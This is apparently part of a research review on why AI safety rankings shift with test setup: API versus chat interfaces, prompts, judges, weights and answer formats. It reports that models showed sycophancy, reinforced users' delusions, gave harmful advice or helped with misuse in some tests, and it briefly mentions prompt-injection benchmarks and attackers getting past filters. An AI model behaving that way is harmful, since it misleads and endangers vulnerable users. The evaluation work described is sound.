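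Anthropic's tests had the reverse problem. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying it left out o3-pro, a version of o3 that uses more computing power, because it was "not compatible with the API that our tooling best supports". OpenAI's documentation page *o3-pro* is consistent with this, listing the model as available through only one of the company's APIs. An unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, mentions two other mismatches. Most of the tests used a text-based harness that departed from OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some tests also relied on prefill, which lets a tester write the beginning of the model's answer and which OpenAI's API does not offer to outsiders.

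Readers can sometimes tell which findings hold despite such a mismatch. According to the summary, Anthropic found o3 better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most measures. If the harness did worsen o3's results, a fairer one would have widened its lead, so the mismatch gives no reason to doubt that finding. Anthropic also found o4-mini more willing than the Claude models to help with misuse. That finding is less certain, because o4-mini is a reasoning model too and the harness may have contributed to its poor result.

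Neither company presented its results as a ranking of products. OpenAI wrote that it was "not aiming for exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", since it had different access to the two companies' models and knew its own far better. It also warned against making sweeping claims based on the results. Anthropic, as quoted by VentureBeat, wanted to learn which harmful actions the models would attempt if given the opportunity, not to estimate how often such opportunities arise in real life.

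The cross-tests are good evidence that two companies' services cannot be matched in every respect, even when both companies cooperate, but they don't show that matching is pointless. OpenAI could match some conditions and told readers about many of those it couldn't, so readers can judge which results to trust. The developer message is the harder problem for a shared setup, because the only way to equalize the test was to remove something useful.

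### The chat product and the API

Researchers usually test models through the API, because software can send thousands of requests that way, but most of the public uses a chat product. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, the study of delusional conversations mentioned earlier, Peter Kirgis, Ben Hawriluk and colleagues tested ChatGPT through both the API and the chat product.

They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, 14 for every combination of two models (ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5) and two interfaces (the ChatGPT website and the API). Each set of 14 began with the same opening messages. Some were about conspiracy theories, some suggested mania or psychosis, and the rest were open-ended speculation. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who was willing to be led. In the chat tests, research assistants copied every message by hand between Kimi K2 and the ChatGPT website. In the API tests,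 they sent the messages to two endpoints (addresses for particular models) that OpenAI provides for evaluating the models in ChatGPT.

Two research assistants graded each response for four negative behaviors: sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice. They also graded it for four positive ones: pushing back, calming things down, changing to a safer topic and referring the user to help. They gave each instance a strength from 1 to 3, and one response could contain several instances. The score is the total strength per turn, averaged over the 14 conversations:

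| | ChatGPT-4o, API | ChatGPT-4o, chat | ChatGPT-5, API | ChatGPT-5, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative behaviors | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| All positive behaviors | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Referring to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

ChatGPT-4o's negative score was 5.3 points higher through the API than in chat. If we treat the conversations as independent, the study's standard errors give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4 to 9.2 points. ChatGPT-5's negative score was 0.3 points lower through the API and its positive score was 1.8 points higher, but with only 14 conversations on each side, chance could explain both differences.

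ChatGPT-5 had a lower negative score than ChatGPT-4o in both interfaces, but its lead was 10.8 points through the API and 5.1 in chat. A researcher who used only the API would have reported an improvement about twice as large as the one users of the website saw. The API results would have been even more misleading for referrals to help. ChatGPT-5 scored 75 times as high as ChatGPT-4o through the API, but the two were almost level in chat.

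The two assistants' overall positive and negative scores for each turn agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.52. GPT-5 also graded all the conversations, and the main results stayed the same whichever of the three graders the researchers used. A quirk of one grader is therefore unlikely to have produced the gap.

The design rules out a few other explanations. The opening messages and the instructions to the simulated user were the same in both interfaces. The research assistants used ChatGPT's temporary chat mode, so memories from earlier conversations cannot have caused the difference. (This also means that the study did not test ChatGPT with its memory, which many people use.)

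Kirgis and colleagues could not separate the remaining causes. They note that the model in the chat product may have had different fine-tuning, a different system prompt, different tools or filters, or a compressed version of the same weights. OpenAI had also announced that ChatGPT might move users in sensitive situations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, and the researchers had no indication that the API did the same. If this happened during the tests, some of the chat responses recorded as ChatGPT-4o's came from another model, which would help explain why the two models looked more alike in chat than through the API.

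In the turn-by-turn scores, ChatGPT-4o began its API conversations with far more escalation and reinforcement of delusions than its chat conversations, but the gap shrank and had closed after about turn 15. This may hint that the system prompt loses influence as a conversation grows, though other explanations are possible. The difference between interfaces probably depends on how long people talk, and many real conversations run well past 20 turns.

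The study gives anyone who wants to protect ChatGPT's users a strong reason to test ChatGPT itself. OpenAI provides these two endpoints so that outsiders can evaluate the chat models, but the one for ChatGPT-4o gave misleading results. Because the causes are unknown, nobody can convert an API score into a chat score, and a result for one model is weak evidence of how the interface would affect the next.

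### What a product test can support

Testing AI products as people use them can support the claim that one product is safer than another. It cannot show that the safer product also has the safer model, because differences in system prompts, filters and tools could explain the result.

A study of free and paid ChatGPT, published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026, shows how easily readers can confuse the two claims. For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Amandeep Jutla and colleagues wrote 79 statements that a person with psychosis might type and 79 neutral prompts of similar length and language. According to Psychiatric News, they gave all 158 to GPT-5 Auto, GPT-4o and the free version of ChatGPT, and collected 474 responses. Two clinicians rated how appropriate each response was without knowing which version had produced it. All three versions often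 gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate responses to the psychotic prompts.

In the study, the odds of a less appropriate rating for the free version were 43 times as high for psychotic prompts as for neutral ones. The preprint, *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, had given this figure as 26, and as 9 for the paid version. Dolan (2026) used the earlier figure in the headline *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*. The figure compares two kinds of prompt within the free version, but a hurried reader could take the headline as a comparison of the free version with the paid one.

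Odds 43 times as high also don't mean that responses fell short 43 times as often. If 10% of responses to neutral prompts fell short, the odds would be 1 to 9. Multiplying by 43 gives odds of 43 to 9, or about 83% of responses, which is roughly eight times as often. Dividing the free version's 26 by the paid version's 9 doesn't compare the two fairly either, because each figure also depends on how well that version handled the neutral prompts. A version could get a higher figure just by doing better on those.

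JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, a press summary, reports that the confidence intervals for the three versions overlapped, but that GPT-5 did better than the free product in the direct comparison across versions. This matters for public health because, according to the summary, people at risk of psychosis may be overrepresented among the economically disadvantaged, who are presumably less likely to pay for a subscription.

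For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the free version did worse because of its model, its system prompt or something else. A developer choosing a model to build on does need to know the cause, but can't learn it from the study. "Free" refers to a tier of service, and a developer who uses a model through the API doesn't get that tier's other features.

The same limit applies to filters. A company's filter protects only the people who reach the model through that company's service, and it may not stop an attacker who has learned to get past it. If the model can be downloaded, users can run it without any filter. In the invented example, B's product has the lower unsafe rate, but anyone who gets around B's filter is using the less safe of the two models. A regulator worried about determined attackers would want the unsafe rates both with and without the filter.

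Product tests also go out of date, sometimes without notice. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results from early October 2025 with mid-August results from SpiralBench, the benchmark they had adapted. They used the same 14 opening messages and GPT-5's grades for both dates. In August, the ChatGPT-5 endpoint showed about ten times as much negative behavior as positive. In October, the endpoint had the same name but showed more positive behavior than negative, by a similar order of magnitude.

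The size of the reversal depends partly on the judge. In the human graders' scores, positive behavior in October was only 2.6 times negative behavior. ChatGPT-4o's endpoint scored about the same on both dates, so a change in the testing procedure is less likely to have caused the reversal. Most likely, OpenAI changed the model or something around it. Its documentation said that the GPT-5 endpoint points to whichever version ChatGPT is currently using, so developers could expect changes. The study could not establish what had changed or when, and without chat tests from August it could not show whether the website's behavior had also shifted.

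The researchers overstate the case when they conclude from this that safety testing is "practically for naught" because a company can alter a system the day after somebody tests it. In August, ChatGPT-5 had scored as much less sycophantic and less prone to escalation than ChatGPT-4o on SpiralBench, and Kirgis and colleagues found the same in October. One model's behavior changed greatly, but the order of the two stayed the same. Two models with closer scores could easily have swapped places.

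Tests of chat products are hard to repeat because nobody outside the company can keep the exact version that was tested. A new system prompt, filter or routing rule may alter the results even if the model stays the same. API models can change too, but an evaluator who downloads a model can keep it and repeat the test years later. Repeating a product test is also expensive when research assistants have to paste in every message by hand.

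A planned release can make a comparison out of date just as quickly. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August 2025, but the OpenAI models in the cross-test results it published on August 27 were the ones that had powered ChatGPT before the launch.

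## Whether models can be ranked apart from their test setup

Safety comparisons rank models either in one shared configuration or with each model in its own native configuration. People who quote the result usually say only that A is safer than B and omit the configurations. Some researchers think this leaves out an essential part of the claim, because a model has no safety rank without a stated configuration. Others accept that the setup can determine which of two similar models ranks as safer, but hold that it rarely changes the ranking when one model is much safer than the other.

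Li and colleagues make the formal case for the skeptical view in *SafetyRepro*. They argue that "A is safer than B" is a claim about the models and their harnesses together, and that nobody can reproduce it without knowing both. They also offer a simple measure of how much a comparison depends on its setup.

### Counting reversals

Take two models, one benchmark and a list of configurations that a reasonable evaluator might choose. Test both models in every configuration on the list. Then count the configurations in which A does better and those in which B does better, and divide the smaller count by the total:

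reversal rate = smaller count / number of configurations

If A wins in every configuration, the smaller count is zero and so is the rate. If each model wins in half of them, the rate is 0.5, its maximum. Any rate above zero means the models' order reverses between at least two configurations on the list.

The highest rate that Li and colleagues found was 0.479, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They tested each pair of models in 48 configurations. In the least stable pair, the model that won less often still won in 23 of them (23/48 = 0.479), and the other won in at most 25. If two evaluators each picked a different configuration at random, they would name opposite winners between 47% and 51% of the time, depending on the number of ties, which is close to the 50% expected if each chose a winner by coin toss.

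A rate of zero is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it covers only the listed configurations, and some of those may be ties. The rate also doesn't account for the size of each win, so a lead of half a point counts as much as a lead of 20 points.

The rate also depends on which configurations are on the list. Ten near-copies of one prompt, for example, would count ten times. On ToxiGen, a benchmark about recognizing implicit hate speech, the rate rose from 0.354 to 0.444 when Li and colleagues removed the less well-documented settings, although one might expect a narrower list to produce more agreement. The figure of 0.479 therefore doesn't estimate how often two real laboratories would disagree. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the list by hand and that it doesn't represent common practice. However, they fixed the settings and the measure before seeing the results, so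 they could not add configurations afterwards to make the rankings look unstable.

### Three models in 48 configurations

The models were Qwen-2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi-1.5 9B, which anyone can download. The labels 7B and 9B mean that a model has roughly 7 or 9 billion parameters, the values a network learns in training.

Besides TruthfulQA and ToxiGen, Li and colleagues used BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, which are about social bias, and XSTest, which looks for needless refusals. They varied four settings:

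- the prompt template, with four versions ranging from the bare question to an instruction to reason step by step
- the number of worked examples in the prompt (none, three or five)
- the sampling, with either no randomness or a temperature of 0.3 or 0.7
- the scoring method

The tests use two scoring methods. In the first, the model writes a response and software searches it for the answer. In the second, the model writes nothing, and the software calculates the probability the model assigns to each possible answer and takes the most probable one as the model's choice. The second method involves no randomness, so it gives 4 × 3 = 12 configurations, while the first gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36, which together make the 48. CrowS-Pairs works only with the second method, so it has just 12.

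The table shows the reversal rate for the least stable pair on each benchmark. It also shows how many of the six possible orders of the three models appeared at least once.

| Benchmark | Reversal rate, all configurations | Orders seen, out of 6 | Rate, written answers only | Rate, probability scoring only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.479 | 5 | 0.361 | 0 |
| BBQ | 0.438 | 4 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
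| ToxiGen | 0.354 | 5 | 0.361 | 0.417 |
| XSTest | 0.292 | 6 | 0.361 | 0.167 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.250 | 3 | – | 0.250 |

On XSTest, all six possible rankings of these three models appeared, so an evaluator could have found a configuration that produced whichever one they wanted. Li and colleagues then kept only the best-documented settings, dropping the step-by-step prompt and the temperature of 0.7. The remaining 27 configurations produced five of the six rankings, missing only the one that depends on the higher temperature.

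They also checked whether the step-by-step prompt had affected the results by producing long responses in which the software couldn't find an answer. This happened for about 9% of those responses on XSTest. All six orders remained after they excluded every configuration in which the software had missed more than 5% of any model's answers.

The result is a little less striking than it sounds, because an order counts even if it appears in only one configuration. XSTest had a lower reversal rate than TruthfulQA, BBQ or ToxiGen.

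Four of the TruthfulQA configurations show what a reversal looks like. They used no worked examples and no randomness, and differed only in the prompt and the scoring. The best model comes first:

| | Written answers | Probability scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | Yi, Mistral, Qwen | Mistral, Qwen, Yi |
| Detailed instructions | Qwen, Yi, Mistral | Mistral, Qwen, Yi |

Yi drops from first to last on the bare question when only the scoring method changes, and Qwen rises from last to first on written answers when only the prompt changes. Li and colleagues repeated these four tests on three different subsets, each with 80% of the questions. The rankings stayed the same, except that Qwen and Yi tied once. For the bare question with written answers, models next to each other in the ranking were at least 15 points apart in every subset. An unlucky choice of questions is therefore a poor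 explanation for these reversals.

A better objection is that the two scoring methods measure different things, since a user would see a written answer but not a ranking of probabilities. If the order of the models changes with the method, the ranking is not necessarily unstable. One model may be better at one thing and another model at the other, as when different athletes win the sprint and the marathon.

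The objection explains some of the reversals. On TruthfulQA, the reversal rate falls from 0.479 for both scoring methods together to 0.361 for written answers alone, and probability scoring always ranks the models in the same order. The rate falls by more on BBQ. But on ToxiGen and XSTest, the rate is slightly higher for written answers alone than for both methods together, so changes in prompts, examples and sampling are enough to reverse the order on those two benchmarks.

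### Differences hidden in the software

Evaluators who agree on every setting may still use different software. Li and colleagues ran nominally the same test on Qwen-2.5 7B in three widely used packages: EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, Stanford's HELM-lite, and Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute. Each package was set to use 300 questions, with no worked examples and no randomness.

| | lm-evaluation-harness | HELM-lite | Inspect |
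|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 46.0% | 61.7% | 67.7% |
| BBQ | not available | 91.0% | 68.3% |

The scores differ by 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and by 22.7 on BBQ, which only two of the packages included. On TruthfulQA, the first package compared the probabilities of the full text of each possible answer, HELM-lite compared the probabilities of the question and each answer joined together, and Inspect labeled the answers A to D and compared the probabilities of the letters alone. The packages also wrapped the questions in different text and drew their own samples of 300, so Li and colleagues could not determine how much each difference contributed.

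This experiment used only one model, so it cannot show a reversal in ranking. If every model gained 22 points by moving from one package to another, the ranking within each package would stay the same. But comparing one model's score from one package with another model's score from a different package could mislead, even if both evaluators reported identical settings. For this reason, the disclosure card that Li and colleagues propose also records the harness.

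Errors in the software can have the same effect. Before publishing, Li and colleagues found eight bugs in their own code. In the most serious one, the software cut off the end of any prompt that exceeded a length limit. The question came at the end, so the model had to answer after seeing only a few worked examples. The bug affected prompts with five examples most.

After the corrections, individual scores changed by as much as 51 points. Yi's scores rose by 3.5 points on average, while Mistral's fell by 1.0 and Qwen's by 0.6. The faulty harness had put Yi at a disadvantage even though all three models ran in it.

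### What three similar models can show

The evidence from *SafetyRepro* is narrow. The models are small and were already well behind the frontier when Li and colleagues tested them. The benchmarks cover truthfulness, bias and needless refusal, but not jailbreaks, long conversations or agents. Li and colleagues therefore call them "alignment-related" and avoid the word "safety".

The models also ran in a compressed form that stores each parameter in four bits, to fit on consumer hardware. This seems to matter less. Li and colleagues repeated 18 of the comparisons at the more usual 16 bits, and the three models ranked in the same order in 17 of them. But a few scores changed a lot, and Yi's score on XSTest fell by 20.7 points in one configuration.

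Size may matter more. Li and colleagues tested larger versions of Qwen and Yi in a small set of configurations (four for most benchmarks) and measured the distance between each model's best and worst scores:

| | Qwen 7B | Qwen 32B | Yi 9B | Yi 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 34.6 points | 6.8 | 13.9 | 2.0 |
| ToxiGen | 21.7 | 3.7 | 10.2 | 4.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 49.4 | 63.1 | 21.7 | 27.5 |
| BBQ | 44.5 | 46.2 | 41.1 | 44.2 |

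The larger models were much steadier on XSTest and ToxiGen, but no steadier on TruthfulQA and BBQ. The finding about all six orders on XSTest may therefore apply only to small models. The table isn't enough to tell, because steadier models can still change rank if their scores are close. Two pairs of models are also too few to establish a trend, as Li and colleagues point out.

The three original models also performed similarly. On the four benchmarks with 48 configurations, their average scores were never more than 9 points apart, while each model's score moved by between 32 and 55 points as the settings changed. Reversals in ranking are to be expected under those conditions. The results in *SafetyRepro* are compatible with the view that large differences survive a change of setup, because the study included no model that was clearly better or worse than the rest.

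Li and colleagues also divide the variation in scores among its sources, using only the written answers. On ToxiGen, the choice of model accounted for 1.8% of the variation and the average effects of the settings for 26.6%. The settings also had the larger share on BBQ and XSTest, and the model had the larger share only on TruthfulQA. When models share a setup, only interactions between model and setting can reverse their order, so the settings' larger share does not necessarily mean that the setup matters more than the model. Interactions made up between 41% and 54% of the variation, though this figure also includes interactions between settings. The average effects matter when the setups are unequal, because they then act as confounds.

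Better scoring might remove some of the reversals. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on knowledge and reasoning questions, using 12 differently worded prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, four downloadable models were ranked under each template by probability scoring, and the average correlation between the rankings was only 0.30. When another model judged whether the written answers were correct, the correlation for the same four models rose to 0.92, so many of the apparent changes in ability had come from the scoring. On GPQA, a set of much harder science questions, the correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.50.

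These results apply only partly to safety. A judge can easily grade answers to a science question because the correct answer is known, but there is usually no answer key for whether a response is harmful. Probability scoring is also sometimes the more stable method, as it was in *SafetyRepro* on three of the four benchmarks that allowed both methods. Li and colleagues did not try a model as judge, so nobody knows how many of their reversals would remain if a model judged the responses.

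### Where large gaps survive

The best evidence for the more optimistic view comes from studies of models that differed widely in safety. *SafetyRepro* compared three similar models, but *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* compared 13 that ranged from cautious to deliberately unsafe. Four were standard models that their developers had trained to follow instructions. Six were versions that other people had trained further, some for finance or medicine. The other three were "abliterated", meaning altered to stop them refusing requests.

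The study separated five benchmarks of harmful requests into their prompts and their scorers. A scorer is a judge model and its instructions. The researchers combined every set of prompts with every scorer, which gave 25 conditions. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded the same answers, so differences between scorers could not come from randomness in the responses.

The scorers had very different standards. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own scorer rated 97% of the responses unsafe. The JailbreakBench scorer, which requires specific harmful details, rated about 12% of the same responses unsafe. A scorer that rates nearly every response unsafe can't distinguish between the models, so the researchers kept the ForbiddenQuestions prompts but left its scorer out of the rankings.

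Despite these differences, the models at the top and bottom of the ranking mostly stayed there. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two of the abliterated models were always among the four least safe. Models in the middle moved more. WiroAI-Finance, a finance model, moved across nine positions, and two others, one for finance and one for medicine, moved across six. An evaluator could have called WiroAI-Finance one of the safer models or one of the less safe ones, depending on the prompts and scorer they chose.

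Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a model at the end of a ranking can move in only one direction, while a model in the middle can move in two. It is also unsurprising that models altered to stop refusing came out as unsafe. The finding shows that the benchmarks can at least detect a model with its safeguards removed, but companies and regulators more often have to choose between models whose developers all tried to make them safe.

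The agreement also depended on the type of harm. When the researchers ranked the models on one type of harm at a time, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.84 for fraud, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. Scorers often disagreed most about requests where an explanation could also help someone cause harm, such as questions about how surveillance cameras can reveal private information. Some scorers penalized any substantial explanation, while others penalized only responses with usable steps. A large lead in a combined score may therefore not show which model handles privacy better.

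In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, the six models all came from major developers, and only the judge's instructions varied. The rankings from the twelve versions agreed well, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.89. Kendall's tau is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if they are opposite. If there are no ties, it converts into the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders:

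share of pairs in opposite orders = (1 − tau) / 2

A tau of 0.89 means that two rankings order 5.5% of pairs differently. Six models make 15 pairs, so two versions of the instructions disagreed on fewer than one pair on average.

The rankings differed mostly in the middle. To test how secure each ordering was, the study repeatedly resampled its 400 harmful requests and checked whether a pair of models switched order between any two versions of the instructions. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched in 83.6% of the samples, and Kimi K2.5 and Sonnet did so in 67.9%. DeepSeek V3's position as the least safe model was secure, because it was at least 5 points worse than the next model under every version.

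The study's own figures don't support its description of the safest position as equally stable. MiniMax M2 had the lowest harmful rate, or tied for it, under all twelve versions, yet it changed places with GPT-4.1 in 51.5% of the samples. Both models had rates of about 5% or less, so the gap between them was small. The stability of their order depends on that gap, even at the end of the list.

A second experiment in the study used three judge models as well as different instructions, and the average tau fell to 0.74. The researchers gave different judges different instructions, so they could not separate the effect of the judges from the effect of the instructions.

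### When the definition of safety changes

Rankings can also change when the same test results are weighted differently. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) gave 121 models 46 tests in nine areas, including jailbreaks, privacy, insecure code and needless refusals. The overall score is the simple average of the nine area scores. But a hospital and a software company would not consider every area equally important, so Deniz and colleagues also calculated scores with different weights for six kinds of user.

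Among the 15 models with the best overall scores, switching from one set of weights to another reversed the order of 27% of pairs on average. Four models came first for at least one kind of user. GPT-4o ranked first with the weights for research and 14th with those for a coding assistant. It had the best privacy score of any model, at 91.1, but scored only 51.4 for resisting jailbreaks, so its rank depended heavily on which counted for more.

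The overall scores of these 15 models ranged only from 75.0 to 81.8. Deniz and colleagues also tried 10,000 random sets of weights on all the models. The resulting rankings had an average tau of 0.775 with the equal-weight ranking, so about 11% of model pairs changed order on average. As in the other studies, the broad groups were fairly stable, but the order within the top group was not.

This ranking lists GPT-5 mini as "GPT-5" and Claude Haiku 4.5 as "Claude-4.5", although both are smaller versions of the models those names suggest. The test conditions also weren't fully equal, although Deniz and colleagues describe them as identical. They ran the proprietary models through the providers' services with content filters on, and the downloadable models on their own machines, presumably without filters.

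Changing the weights given to each measurement, unlike changing the other settings, changes what the user means by "safe". Two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about the weights. Changing the benchmark also changes the meaning of "safe" to some extent.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared four agent benchmarks and found that their safety rankings differed. It links the disagreement to differences in design, such as where the pressure to misbehave comes from and how each benchmark scores the agent's behavior.

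The four benchmarks test different behavior. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out a harmful task for its user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether it resists prompt injection. ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks rules under pressure to meet a performance target. A model that is good at refusing its user can still be bad at ignoring a planted instruction. The five benchmarks in the crossed study, by contrast, all took their categories of harm from companies' usage policies, which probably helped the highest- and lowest-ranked models keep their positions.

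Even benchmarks with more in common can disagree. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran 26 small models through five sets of safety tests. Rankings varied substantially on three sets and were steadier on the other two, and the study attributes the steadier rankings partly to shorter, simpler prompts. In separate work, David Gringras found almost no consistency in models' safety across benchmarks. The claim that large differences between models persist across test setups is plausible for one kind of risk at a time, but it has much less support for safety in general.

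### Shared changes and unequal changes

Several of these studies report tau, which makes it possible to put their results on one scale:

| What changed | Models | Average tau | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, examples, sampling and scoring (TruthfulQA) | 3 | 0.05 | 47% |
| Prompt, examples, sampling and scoring (XSTest) | 3 | 0.16 | 42% |
| Weights for six kinds of user | top 15 | 0.455 | 27% |
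| Judge's instructions and judge model | 6 | 0.74 | 13% |
| Random weights, compared with equal weights | all | 0.775 | 11% |
| Judge's instructions only | 6 | 0.89 | 5.5% |

Only the first two rows, both from *SafetyRepro*, involve changes to what the models read, and they show by far the least agreement. Those rows also have the most similar models and include changes to scoring, so they do not establish that inputs matter more than judges or weights. The high figures in the lower rows are not evidence about inputs. The judge-prompt study graded a fixed set of responses twelve times, and *aiXamine* recalculated averages from a fixed set of scores. The crossed study used different requests but always gave the same ones to every model. None of the three gave one model a longer input, a different history or an extra tool and then checked whether the ranking held.

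They also changed conditions for all the models at once, which is the easier case. The published harmful rates from the judge-prompt study show how much easier. As long as one version of the instructions applies to all six models, only two of the 15 pairs ever appear in strictly opposite orders. Now suppose that each model could get a different version. An ordering is then certain to hold only if the safer model's highest rate is below the other model's lowest:

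| | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |

Only five of the 15 pairs pass. DeepSeek V3 came last whenever all the models had the same judge, but a lenient judge for DeepSeek and a strict one for GLM-5 would make DeepSeek look 13 points safer than GLM-5. DeepSeek's disadvantage against GPT-4.1 is more robust, since its lowest rate is still more than twice GPT-4.1's highest.

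*SafetyRepro* reports much wider ranges. On TruthfulQA, Qwen's score ran from 14.0% to 69.3% and Yi's from 36.9% to 73.2%. An evaluator who took the two scores from different configurations could report that Yi was ahead by 59 points or that Qwen was ahead by 32. Few people would produce such an extreme mismatch by accident, but when two models are tested in different setups, the settings alone could produce a gap that would look decisive in a shared setup.

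The score gap needed to rank one model above another depends on how far the unequal condition can move each model's score. If the models were tested with different input lengths, histories or tools, an evaluator would need to know how much each model's score varies with that specific condition. Knowing how much scores vary across judges or weights is not a substitute.

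## Prompt and answer format

Evaluators can ask a model the same question with different wording, with or without a list of possible answers, and after different standing instructions. These seemingly minor choices can determine how models rank in tests of knowledge.

*A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three small models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects. Each question followed several worked examples, and the researchers changed only the character that separated one example from the next. They tried 30 characters, including commas, question marks and hash signs. Scores differed between the best and worst characters by 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. Even though all three models received the same character each time, the researchers could put any of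 them first by choosing which character to use.

Larger models were no steadier. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" between the examples and 33.0% with "?". Its average over all the characters was 69.3%, though, so most of them gave much higher scores than "?" did. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews other studies of this kind and also reports that the problem persists in larger models.

Rankings can also stay the same when the format changes. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared 850 pairs of answers to news questions, with one answer in each pair given with a list of options and the other without. The chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats. But news questions have known correct answers, which makes them easier to score than most safety questions.

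### The same questions with and without options

*SafetyRepro* varied its prompt templates together with other settings, and only on small models. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested much larger models and ran a separate experiment on answer format. He heavily revised the study on October 1, 2026, and the new figures replace those he published in March.

The format experiment used 220 multiple-choice questions and a version of each without the options. The 70 questions on sycophancy describe a user with strong views and ask for the model's opinion, to test whether it simply agrees. Another 60 came from BBQ, a social bias benchmark in which each question follows a short passage about people from different groups. In about half of these 60, the passage doesn't contain the answer, and the correct response is to say so. The rest came from TruthfulQA (30), MMLU (50) and a set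 of factual questions about AI (10).

Five models answered every question in both formats. Each model did this twice, once directly and once through a harness that asked the full question three times and merged the answers. The table shows the share of safe or correct answers.

| | With options | Open | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
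| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Removing the options raised the three safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. If one developer reported a sycophancy score from multiple-choice questions and another from open-ended ones, the format alone could produce a 20-point gap between similar models.

The size of the change also depended on the model, most of all on sycophancy. These are the shares of answers that did not simply side with the user:

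| | With options | Open | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | +2.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | +32.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | +16.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | +31.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | +14.3 |

GPT-5.2 leads Opus 4.6 by 15 points when the options are listed and trails it by 15 when they are not. Gringras presents this as the format changing the models' ranking, but chance could explain either lead. With only 70 questions, the margin of error on a 15-point lead is roughly 16 points, if we count the two runs of each question as one and treat the models as independent. His main study used 500 sycophancy questions with options, and Opus still led by 49.0% to 42.5% when the models answered directly.

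The evidence that the format affected the two models unequally is stronger than the evidence that it reversed their order. Opus gained 30 points more than GPT-5.2, with a margin of error of about 22 points by the same rough method. An unequal effect that large could easily reverse the order of two models, though it is doubtful that it did here.

On BBQ, the open format nearly erased the differences between models. When questions came with answer options, scores ranged from 90.0% for GPT-5.2 to 96.7% for DeepSeek. Without options, every model scored at least 97.5%, and the best and worst models differed by three answers out of 120. Someone who saw only the multiple-choice results might conclude that GPT-5.2 is noticeably more biased than DeepSeek.

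### Two formats, two ways of scoring

The two formats were also scored differently. Software read the chosen letter from the multiple-choice answers, while Gemini 3 Flash judged the open ones. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of each gap comes from the models' behavior and how much from a lenient or strict judge.

In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a post about the March version, Gringras argued that leniency was an unlikely explanation. A lenient judge should also have raised the scores on MMLU and the AI facts, but neither rose. This is some evidence against leniency, but the judge had different instructions for each benchmark, so it could have been lenient on sycophancy and strict on MMLU. The result for the AI facts is also very uncertain, because it is based on ten questions and its 95% confidence interval runs from −16 to +15 points.

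The revised paper accepts these objections. The post had reported 18 checks on the format result with no failures. The revision drops that count and discloses that an unblinded Opus 4.6 agent carried out several of the checks. One of these checks covered 30 open BBQ answers and found none that the judge had wrongly called safe. Gringras says that a blinded human re-score would be stronger evidence.

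The question format could plausibly cause a real change in behavior on sycophancy. The list of options includes the answer the user wants to hear, so the model can agree by picking a letter. In the open version, it has to write its own opinion. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

Software that extracts the chosen letter from a response can make mistakes that affect some models more than others. Llama 4 often reasons at length and mentions several options before it settles on one. When the software took the last answer in the response instead of the first, Llama 4's accuracy in one BBQ test rose from 76.7% to 93.0%, while the other models' scores barely changed. Taking the first answer would have made Llama 4 look far more biased because of how it lays out its answers.

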